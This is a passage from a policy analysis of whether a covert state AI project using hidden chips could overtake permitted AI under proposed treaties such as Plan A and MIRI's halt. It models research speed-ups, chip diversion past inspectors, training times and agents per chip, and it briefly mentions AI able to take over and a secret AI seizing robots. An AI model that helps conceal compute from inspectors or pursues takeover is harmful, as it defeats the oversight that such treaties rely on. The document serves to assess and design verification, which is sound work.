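Whitfill and Wu measured labour using estimates of total headcount, which include sales and office staff. They took wages from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. They priced computing at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They had no data on research compute for most years, so they started from Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. According to news reports, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

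They then estimated the elasticity in two ways. When they measured experiment compute in operations, they got 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes. When they counted how many near-frontier-size experiments a company could run, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and computing are needed in fixed proportions.

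The results differ because frontier training runs kept growing. A computing operation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, and companies shifted their spending towards computing, as they would if the two were substitutes. But a frontier-sized experiment needed so many more operations that its price rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests that they could not easily replace them with more researchers.

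The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu note that if the operations version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the answer, and it does. However, they calculated research compute as a fixed ratio of training compute, which could itself explain the change. The fixed ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments a lab has enough compute to run never changes in their data. The second estimate therefore depends on changes in headcount, and they warn that it could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

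The first estimate is also less certain than it looks. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They describe these results as similar, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, though its margin of error includes 1. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would cap the pace of research at around 325 times the starting level. A ceiling that high would be unlikely to hold back a secret project, so the implications of 0.89 for such a project are much closer to those of 2.58 than to those of zero.

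### The case that experiments are a weak constraint

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that once AI does AI research, each improvement could speed up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It sets the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments at 1, so a shortage of experiments slows research but never caps it. Epoch AI objected that the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, which, with equal weights, would cap research at about five times its starting pace. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI.

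Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists typically measured manufacturing's elasticities of substitution while the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is abundant. AI researchers can also test ideas on smaller models, an option with no equivalent in a factory. They can stop failing runs early or design one trial to answer several questions.

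Davidson adds that the manufacturing studies counted additional workers, not better ones. For a forecasting project, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median guess was six times faster. This argument applies less well to a project that uses current agents, because in the public tests agents were worst at judging which experiments to run and what the results meant, the skills that would let a better researcher manage with fewer experiments.

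More efficient code and training methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a method halves the compute needed to train a model of given ability, a project can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help if experiments must stay close to the size of frontier runs, because developers use the freed compute to train better models at the same scale. But if a secret project has a fixed goal, better methods shrink its final run, so a test at a tenth of that size shrinks as well.

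Davidson's best argument against the need for frontier-sized experiments is historical. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so those chips could run fewer experiments near that size. Yet training methods kept improving. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which scarcer experiments would have slowed progress however many researchers joined the field. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.8, because the number of researchers and their total compute both grew enormously over the same years. The fall in the number of possible frontier experiments also suggests that Whitfill and Wu were wrong to treat that number as constant.

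Davidson's best guess for the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, unlimited researchers could speed up progress 32-fold. The guess relies mainly on conversations with AI researchers and a sense that a maximum speed-up below tenfold would be implausible. Davidson says that values within this range give similar results at first, but with equal weights, a hundred times as many researchers already speed up progress sixfold at 0.83 and tenfold at 1. For a thousand times as many, the figures are 10-fold and 32-fold.

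### The case that experiments set the pace

Companies' budgets show how much they value experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to final training runs. The total comes from press reports of figures that OpenAI showed investors, and Epoch AI estimated the cost of final training runs model by model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

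Some of the other $4.5 billion went to things other than experiments, but Epoch AI can't tell how much. Denain and Wu add that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between trials and when jobs fail. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending. But a secret project would be short of chip-days, and idle chips use those up too.

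At $2 per H100-hour, $4.5 billion buys about 94 million chip-days. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100e would supply 3.65 million chip-days in a year, or about 4 percent as much, even if the project used every chip for experiments.

OpenAI's budget does not show how much it could have achieved with fewer experiments. Its researchers were scarce and expensive in 2024, so buying more compute may have been the easiest way to make them more productive. A company with 20,000 expert agents might choose differently. However, if OpenAI's staff could have got most of the same results from small, well-chosen trials, the company wasted billions of dollars, and Z.ai and MiniMax, which had much less money, made the same mistake.

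*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), shows that the need for experiments can seriously constrain research even if there is no ceiling on what extra researchers can add. They set the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at 1 and give compute about two thirds of the weight. With compute fixed, doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only 26 percent, and a hundredfold increase raises it less than fivefold. They measure returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress can speed itself up without more chips only if that number is above 1. Accounting for compute cuts their estimate to about a third of its value, which is below 1.

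Some advances help only in large runs, so a project would need at least a few large experiments however many researchers it had. This is the strongest technical reason to expect that more researchers could not fully make up for fewer experiments.

### How the 2026 models treat experiments

Three studies from September and October 2026 examine whether AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people. They treat experiments very differently.

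Chan and colleagues review the evidence on experiments and call it mixed. They accept that an explosion would probably be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they don't know whether experiments have to. In their most striking calculation, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, but this assumes that neither compute nor data limits progress.

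*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats experiments and the agents' inference as separate inputs, each weighted by its share of spending. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability scale made research at least 15 percent more productive. Surveyed Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent for each of the 16 points gained since early 2025. Even this is probably too high, according to the paper. Its calculation uses years in which experiment compute roughly tripled annually, and a project with a fixed stock of chips could not match that growth. Two of its authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that experiments are one of several possible bottlenecks, and that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them.

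In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, people can't keep up with the tasks AI can't do. Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs 200,000 times and found an explosion in 49 percent of cases. Efficiency was usually the limiting factor. The model includes only the computing used for inference, so the 49 percent figure assumes that experiments are never scarce.

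| Source | Treatment of experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Elasticity of 1 | Progress could speed itself up |
| Ho and Whitfill | Elasticity of 1, two thirds of the weight on computing | Returns too low for an explosion |
| Chan and colleagues, main calculation | Left out | Tenfold faster progress in 1.5 years |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Separate input, weighted by spending | Below the threshold, but getting closer |
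| Tadepalli | Left out | Explosion in 49 percent of cases |

The more optimistic results come from models that omit experiments or make them fairly easy to replace. Better evidence would have to come from inside AI companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests an easier option, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

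A secret project may need only a single tenfold efficiency gain, not an explosion, and a treaty that lasts for decades would give it time. But on Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, so a tenfold gain would take about 7.6 times as much new research as the whole field had already done. The estimate mostly concerns the cost of running models, so it is only a rough guide to training. Thousands of agents might do that much research in a reasonable time, but only if they didn't have to wait for experiments.

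### Dividing a small stock of chips

A secret project's agents and experiments draw on the same stock of chips. Suppose that an even split is best at first, and that a better seed model then makes each chip used for agents do 100 times as much research. If the project can move its chips freely, the CES formula with equal weights gives these results:

| Elasticity | Best share of chips for experiments | Pace of research |
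|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 3.3× |
| 0.8 | 72% | 6× |
| 1 | 50% | 10× |
| 2 | 1% | 50× |

If agents and experiments are complements, better agents make experiments more valuable, so the project should move chips from agents to experiments, while if they are substitutes, it should move chips the other way. The formula can also give very unrealistic results. At the elasticity of 2 in the last row, it implies that a project could make progress with no experiments at all, but few AI researchers would trust an untested training method.

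OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not say how large the share was at the start, and the increase may only mean that the agents had become good enough to use.

A shortage of chips slows a project at any elasticity. In the formula, a tenth of the chips, divided in the same way between researchers and experiments, gives a tenth of the research effort. The actual slowdown may be smaller, because a smaller group of researchers duplicates less work. In one published model of a covert project, progress slows sixfold when compute falls tenfold. The elasticity determines how much a better seed model can make up for the shortage.

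The need for large experiments matters most when the project can't move its chips freely. Suppose it has 10,000 H100e in a hundred separate groups of 100. Each group can run agents or small experiments, and in a month it can complete a training run of almost 8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is probably large enough to be a useful test for a final run of 10^24 FLOP, since it is about a thirteenth of the size, but it is less than a thousandth of a final run of 10^26 FLOP. A project with modest goals might therefore do nearly all of its testing on scattered chips, while a more ambitious one would need larger clusters or would have to rely on extrapolating from smaller runs.

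Davidson also argues that the elasticity differs between kinds of research, which is probably the best way to reconcile the evidence. Agents can filter training text or adjust settings using quick, small trials, so a project with many agents and few linked chips could still do a lot of that work. It would have few chances to test a method that helps only at large scale, and extra agents would help there only if they were good at choosing which ideas to test. With agents like those in the public tests, such a project would be more likely to shrink its final training run by a factor of two or three than by a factor of ten.

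## A published model of a covert project with half a million chips

The AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, has tried to calculate how fast a secret project could advance using hidden chips. The calculation is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends a deal between the United States and China to slow AI down. According to Astral Codex Ten, the answer for a covert project is "somewhere north of a decade". A supplement to the scenario describes the model, and the team behind it has explained its main inputs and results in posts and replies to readers.

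Plan A would let AI progress continue under supervision, whereas MIRI's treaty would halt it. In the scenario, governments pause training in 2029 and let research restart in 2030. AI matches the best human experts by 2035, and governments hold it there until 2040, when they allow a careful move to superintelligence. Without a deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. A covert project under Plan A therefore has to overtake permitted AI that is also improving, before anyone finds the chips.

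### How many chips a state could divert

The supplement to AI Futures Project's *Plan A* considers a well-run Chinese effort that starts setting chips aside a year before the deal, while the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It gives an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the share of the world's AI compute that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quotes this interval from the supplement in the discussion of *Plan A*, a post on further research.

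In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the version where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent of the total. That is slightly fewer than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

The discussion also gives 1.5 million H100e as the authors' median estimate of what China could divert. This fits the percentages if the stock keeps growing during 2029. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, reports that the authors equate 0.001 percent of world compute with 2,800 H100e. That implies a world total of 280 million H100e, so 1.5 million would be about half a percent.

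One of the authors told the reader that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection". The diversion estimate already excludes efforts discovered at the start, so "detection" presumably means finding the chips or the project later. If so, 1.5 million would be how many a state could set aside, not how many the authors expect it to keep.

In Hamamoto's scenario, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100e declare them first, and within a year inspectors have accounted for every company with more than 2,800. Inspectors cannot trace about 1 percent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images reveal half of those, and governments offer money and amnesty for the rest. An amnesty would do little to persuade a government that hid its chips on purpose.

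Half a million chips would have been about 2.5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. By 2029, inspectors could account for 99.75 percent of all chips and still miss that many. If the project could link all of its chips, it could break a low training cap within days, without any new methods. This matters less in Plan A, because permitted developers have far more compute and models well beyond those of 2026. The covert project has to do new research to overtake them, and the published model is mostly about how long that research would take.

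### From fewer chips to slower research

The best guess in the paper is that cutting research compute tenfold makes the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The paper describes this relationship as central to estimating how well any limit on compute would work. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The guess also depends on how far extra research agents can make up for missing experiments, which nobody has measured well.

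To apply the rule, one needs the gap between the covert project and its rivals. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e goes to AI research, which is 200 times the covert project's 500,000. If every tenfold cut has the same effect, then:

Slowdown = 6^(log10 of the gap)

For a 200-fold gap the logarithm is 2.3, and 6^2.3 is about 62. At the ends of the authors' interval, the slowdown would be 18-fold or 120-fold. This is only an illustration, because the authors gave their rule for a single tenfold cut and did not publish this calculation. The table repeats it for two other gaps:

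| Comparison | Gap | Slowdown at 3.5 per tenfold cut | At 6 | At 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e against all AI research | 200 | 18× | 62× | 120× |
| 1.5 million H100e against all AI research | 67 | 10× | 26× | 44× |
| Covert project against a leading developer | 30 | 6× | 14× | 22× |

The 30-fold gap between the covert project and a leading developer before the deal comes from a reply by the team in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. If the covert project had 500,000 H100e, that developer would have had about 15 million.

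Hamamoto reports an estimate by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, that in an unrestricted race AI would take about a year to go from automating coding to being able to take over. A 62-fold slowdown would stretch that to about 62 years, so a project that began in 2030 would finish in the 2090s. With a 14-fold slowdown, it would finish in about 2044.

A reader who worked through the scenario found that the covert project reaches AI at the level of top experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The reader was baffled that the project took more than ten years to do what looked like one year of work. An author replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and compared the project's half million chips with 200 million.

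The 30-fold gap fits the dates much better than the 200-fold gap that reply suggests. It is also the fairer comparison, because in a race a leading company would reach superintelligence using only its own chips, and rival companies would be repeating much of each other's work. The close match with 2044 is probably partly luck, though, because the simple formula leaves out the methods the covert project picks up from permitted research.

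The formula is more useful for showing how uncertain the result is. With a 30-fold gap, the paper's interval for the finish date runs from about 2036 to 2052. At the early end, the covert project would have superintelligence four years before the permitted projects. "More than a decade" is therefore a central estimate, and people designing a treaty could not safely treat it as a minimum. The paper says that several of its authors had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

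The project must also stay hidden for all that time. The team puts the chance that it reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent. Another estimate from within the team is about 20 percent, but it also counts cases where a covert project is only on course to overtake the permitted ones and so forces them to speed up.

Part of the authors' confidence depends on technology that does not exist yet. They expect that by 2040, lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data will have ruled out a covert project. One author thinks such lie detectors are about two-thirds likely in this scenario. The authors think inspectors would very likely find a project of this size even without these tools, but they are less sure.

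### Why the plan adds chips and slows new methods

Permitted developers can improve their models with more chips or better methods. Plan A relies mainly on chips, because a covert project can start using a published training method at once but gains nothing when a company builds a supervised data centre.

Hamamoto's scenario has a world stock of 60 billion H100e in 2034. If the covert project still had its original 500,000, it would have about one chip for every 120,000 elsewhere. Permitted developers could stay ahead of it for years without inventing much.

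The growth makes inspection harder, however. If inspectors missed 0.001 percent of 60 billion chips, 600,000 would be unaccounted for, more than the covert project started with. Inspectors would have to follow nearly every new chip from the factory, because no audit based on sampling could be that precise.

Plan A also requires companies to publish nearly all their AI research, which seems to work against the aim of keeping methods from a covert project. The authors want openness because it lets outsiders check whether a model is safe and whether anyone has given it hidden loyalties. One of them has compared it with two more secretive arrangements:

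| How permitted research is handled | Share of permitted progress a covert project could use | Share of safety-relevant information the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all methods | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors see the methods and release edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The 38 percent assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from training compute. About two thirds of the progress in methods and data would leak, and the rest would stay secret because companies would not have to publish all their data. Theft of model weights would give the covert project about a tenth of what permitted developers gained from compute. Half of 67 percent plus half of 10 percent is roughly 38 percent. These inputs are all personal guesses, but they show the trade-off. The preferred arrangement would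 allow about five times as much leakage as the strictest one so that the public can see what companies are doing.

Stolen weights could help a covert project more than any published method. Once permitted AI reaches the level of top experts, a project that copied such a model would have a seed model far better than anything it could have trained by then. It could also try distillation, training its own model on the answers of a better one. The authors expect monitoring to stop people from using permitted models for secret AI research, and they list better limits on distillation among the problems that still need work.

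### Whether regulators could hold methods back

Openness is safe only if the methods that companies publish improve slowly. The hope in *AI 2040* is that companies will invest less in research that every competitor can copy. A critic in the discussion of the scenario replied that the company that finds a method can still use it first. Another participant reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, had largely conceded this on a podcast, saying that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

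Regulation may not be able to hold back new methods. Another critic imagined an Indian company publishing a training dataset that seems only to make its model more pleasant to use. In this scenario, academics slowly notice that the model has also become smarter. By the time American officials raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The critic doubted that governments could slow new methods by more than a factor of two through regulation, but was much more confident that they could control physical objects such as chips. MIRI's drafters face the same difficulty in deciding which research to ban.

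A ban on using a method also does little to stop a state that is already cheating. Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that companies under the plan may study new algorithms if they publish them, and regulators then decide which are too dangerous to use. A covert project could read the published work and immediately use the methods that permitted developers would obey the ban on, which could give it an advantage over the developers who paid for the research.

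The best remedy proposed is to steer research towards scale-dependent methods, which work well in large runs and poorly in small ones. The AI Futures Project wants to find ways to reward developers for such methods. Davidson suggests also designing new methods and new chips together, so that the software runs very inefficiently on older hidden chips. The history of training methods gives the idea some support, but half a million chips is not a small cluster. To exclude a project that size, a method would have to be useful only in runs well above 10^26 FLOP, and researchers cannot simply choose to discover such methods.

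### A far more efficient method on modest hardware

Some critics think the covert project's shortage of chips could suddenly stop mattering. One reader of *AI 2040* argued that researchers will probably find and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Restricting giant data centres would then only delay the danger.

By one estimate, running a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second. Another reader calculated that 1.5 million H100e could perform 1.5 million to 6 million times as many. If someone worked out how to make chips learn as efficiently as brains do, a tiny fraction of the hidden stock might be enough, and a 200-fold shortage of compute would be no protection.

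The team replied that there have been few sudden leaps to architectures that work with much less compute than the frontier uses. People have long been able to think about brain-like designs without success, which suggests the problem is hard. The team would worry more if Plan A put much more effort into the search than the world already does, and it asked for an argument that Plan A would do so.

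The covert project might itself be a reason to expect such a leap. It would run large numbers of research agents for more than a decade, with no regulator to stop them from exploring any idea, and the record of human researchers may not predict what they would find. But the agents in public tests so far have mostly rediscovered known ideas. A leap looks unlikely in any given year, though the model's estimate of more than a decade does not rule one out.

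The reader who raised the objection wanted governments to forbid researchers from sharing new methods and to license the few people allowed to know them. One author saw some benefit in this, but thought that restricting speech would leave the public less able to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims. Another participant argued that a more serious problem was the reader's proposal to place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories, because both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, and they are the two parties best able to hide chips. Secrecy would keep the method from companies and criminals, but not from the two governments, which are the most likely to cheat.

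### What happens to the extra chips if the deal fails

Building more chips protects against a covert project but makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes the intelligence explosion five times faster, which is slightly below the authors' figure. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

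These figures apply the rule across a 10,000-fold change, a much wider range than in the covert project calculation, and something else would probably slow progress first. The direction is still hard to dispute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepts it. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he warned that a renewed race would have ten or even a hundred times more compute, so if the deal breaks down, governments should destroy the data centres built since it was made.

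The plan is meant to make that destruction easy. Each country would put its new data centres where it could not defend them from the other, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither could expect to keep them, and both would be left with roughly the number of chips they had before.

Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. If the United States cheated, China could respond only by losing its own data centres too, along with the factories and robots that could quickly replace them. By 2040 those might make up most of its economy. The United States could also have copied out its best model and methods before the attack. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, and here the same fear would discourage China from enforcing the deal. A delay of a few days might also be too long if the explosion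 took less than a day.

Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite plan, in which governments would stop building chips and let methods improve slowly. They could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, whereas a government that had spent years building data centres would be very reluctant to tear them down. The main drawbacks are that the resulting AI might be harder to understand and that better methods would leak to covert projects. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a version of its plan based on limiting chips would be easier to enforce.

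The choice depends on which failure is more likely. The team puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50 percent, and the chance that a covert project reaches top-expert AI undetected at about 10 percent. On those estimates, limiting the number of chips is the better choice, unless governments really would destroy the new data centres. But the 10 percent estimate assumes that permitted developers have a growing lead in compute. If methods rather than compute drove progress, a covert project with half a million chips would have a better chance.

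### Why 100,000 hidden chips matter more under a halt

The scenario also includes Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier AI. One reader proposed strengthening it by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the halt failed, countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild before they could race again.

An author replied that a halt might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make small covert projects more important. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage because permitted AI would be far ahead, whereas under a halt no one else would be advancing. The author imagined a project that by 2040 had made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and was a few years away from fully automating AI research. At Epoch AI's sixfold annual rate of improvement, today's whole industry would need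 at most 2.6 years to make that efficiency gain, so the hidden researchers could work far more slowly and still make it by 2040. The author did not think the outcome was obvious.

MIRI's treaty also imposes a halt, so a number of hidden chips that might be a minor problem under Plan A could be a serious threat under MIRI's treaty.

The reader was less worried, thinking that governments that had blown up their own chip factories would be serious about the treaty. The reader put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent, and thought other countries would then probably bomb it. A secret AI would also have few robots or data centres to take over in a world that had given them up. The reader also understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, and a state could not easily replace them if no factory were making more.

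If chips wear out that quickly, Plan A's covert project, which needs 14 years, would lose most of its half million chips long before it finished, unless it could keep diverting new ones from factories under inspection. The state could make the chips last longer by running only some of them at a time, but then the research would take even longer.

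## One thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand hidden chips, used in each way

Plan A's covert project has five times as many chips as the largest stock that thorough audits would probably leave hidden. With 100,000 H100e, a state could train a 2026-class frontier model directly in about a month, so it would not need better methods to match what others already have. With 1,000 H100e, direct training would take about eight years. Research could shorten that to between one and four years, but only if research on so few chips can produce a large efficiency gain.

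The comparison rests on these assumptions:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Peak speed of one H100e | 10^15 FLOP per second |
| Share of peak speed used in the final run | 40% |
| Share of peak speed used in experiments | 30% |
| Training run to be matched | 10^26 FLOP, or 5 × 10^26 |
| Research period | One year, using every hidden chip |
| Share of research chips used for experiments | 20% or 80% |
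| Efficiency gain (E) | 3, 6 or 36 |

Experiments get a lower figure because they leave chips idle more often. At the sixfold annual rate, gains of 6 and 36 equal one and two years of the industry's progress. The gain of 3 represents methods that would cut the compute needed sixfold in a full-sized run but only threefold in a smaller one. The calculations also assume that no chips fail and that the state can link as many chips as the final run needs.

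### How long direct training takes

An H100e running at 40 percent of peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days. The earlier figure of four million was for chips at 30 percent. At 40 percent, the run would take 7.9 years on 1,000 chips, 290 days on 10,000 and 29 days on 100,000.

Kaplan said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some took considerably less. Since June, Anthropic has suggested that regulation of large developers should start at 10^25 FLOP. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 29 days.

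According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the Claude figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. backslashN called the figure really bad news for treaties that rely on tracking compute, because unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to be dangerous. The arithmetic supports that worry for a stock of 10,000 chips or more.

A state might still need more than 10^26 FLOP to match Claude. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors, and a state would not have Anthropic's unpublished methods. The largest training run in Epoch AI's data, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Repeating it would take 40 years on 1,000 chips, four years on 10,000 and 145 days on 100,000.

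The most capable Claude models may also be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since have cut the requirement to about 10^26 FLOP. These are one outsider's estimates, but they support using 10^26 FLOP for a model near the 2026 frontier.

The limits in MIRI's draft treaty are far lower. Even 1,000 hidden chips could reach its ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, without any research. But a model trained that way would be well behind the frontier. To match a 10^26 FLOP model without crossing the threshold, a project would need to make training 100 times more efficient.

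### How many agents a chip can run

Hidden chips used for research first have to run agents. The number of agents a chip can run is the number of tokens it produces per second divided by the number each agent writes per second.

DeepSeek published figures for its own service in early 2025. In 24 hours its models wrote 168 billion tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). The service used an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s but have slower connections. So:

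168 billion ÷ (1,814 chips × 86,400 seconds) = about 1,070 tokens per second per chip

1,070 ÷ 21 = about 51 agents per chip

If output falls in proportion to model size, a model ten times larger would allow about five agents per chip.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for every eight H100s, about 2.6 times DeepSeek's average per chip. But that test used inputs of 2,000 tokens, and research agents read much more. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* replayed real coding sessions in which the median input was 88,000 tokens and a tenth of inputs exceeded 272,000. A chip has to hold data about all of that text in memory, so it can run fewer agents at once.

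A June 2026 test called AgentPerf directly measured how many agents a chip can run at once, using the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. An Nvidia H200 could run 1.4 agents and the newer GB300 could run 57.5, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. Nvidia, which published the results and sells both chips, says the test required 20 or 60 tokens per second for each agent. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so 57.5 agents per chip is about 23 per H100e.

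| Model and hardware | Agents per H100e | On 1,000 H100e | On 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2025 service, H800 | 51 | 51,000 | 5.1 million |
| Model ten times larger, H800 | 5 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 | 23 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 | 1.4 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Model ten times larger than V4 Pro, H200 | 0.14 | 140 | 14,000 |

The best models may need even more chips per agent than the tenfold adjustment implies. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could support. Its figures imply that those chips could support 11 to 57 times fewer agents with today's most capable models than with V4 Pro.

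The table also shows that a state hiding its newest chips would be able to run many more agents than a count in H100-equivalents suggests. Two stocks of 10,000 H100e could train a model equally fast, but a stock of GB300s would run about 16 times as many agents as a stock of H200s. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accounts for memory and connections between chips as well as arithmetic, and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in the same year.

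Even so, the number of agents rarely limits the project. Li and Bye count an agent as one session running continuously, so each works about as many hours as four full-time employees. At five agents per chip, even 1,000 chips could run 5,000 agents, about as many as the leading AI companies have technical staff, though the agents may not be able to do the same work. Tadepalli calls it implausible that first-year computer science students, however many there were, could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Extra copies of a seed model may not make up for its poor judgement either.

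### A year of research followed by a smaller run

Suppose each project spends a year on research and then makes its final run. A gain of 3 cuts the run from 2.9 million chip-days to 965,000, a gain of 6 to 482,000, and a gain of 36 to 80,000. The table gives the total time in days, including the year of research:

| | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To match a run of 10^26 FLOP** | | | |
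| Direct route | 2,890 | 289 | 29 |
| Research route, gain of 3 | 1,330 | 461 | 375 |
| Research route, gain of 6 | 847 | 413 | 370 |
| Research route, gain of 36 | 445 | 373 | 366 |
| **To match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP** | | | |
| Direct route | 14,500 | 1,450 | 145 |
| Research route, gain of 3 | 5,190 | 847 | 413 |
| Research route, gain of 6 | 2,780 | 606 | 389 |
| Research route, gain of 36 | 767 | 405 | 369 |

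Every chip is busy throughout, so the faster route also uses fewer chip-days. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, research is better on 1,000 chips and worse on 10,000 or 100,000, whichever gain the project achieves. On 10,000 chips, a year of research takes 3.65 million chip-days, more than the direct run.

The two routes take equally long when a year of research uses exactly as many chip-days as the better methods save. This gives a crossover point, the stock below which research saves compute:

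| Run to be matched | Gain of 3 | Gain of 6 | Gain of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 5,300 H100e | 6,600 H100e | 7,700 H100e |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 26,000 H100e | 33,000 H100e | 39,000 H100e |

The crossover depends much more on the size of the run than on the gain. Halving the research period would double every figure in the table. In chip-days, the limit is the same for every stock of chips. To save compute on a run of 10^26 FLOP, the research must use less than 1.9 million chip-days for a gain of 3, 2.4 million for a gain of 6, or 2.8 million for a gain of 36.

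These tables are generous to the smallest project, because they assume that it finds the same gain in a year as a project with a hundred times as many chips. Its budget for experiments suggests how hard that would be. Suppose the project wants to test its methods in runs a tenth the size of its final run. With a gain of 6, each test would be about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 64,000 chip-days. At five agents per chip, a year of research would allow:

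| | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiments use 20% of chips** | | | |
| Agents | 4,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Large tests | 1 | 11 | 110 |
| **Experiments use 80% of chips** | | | |
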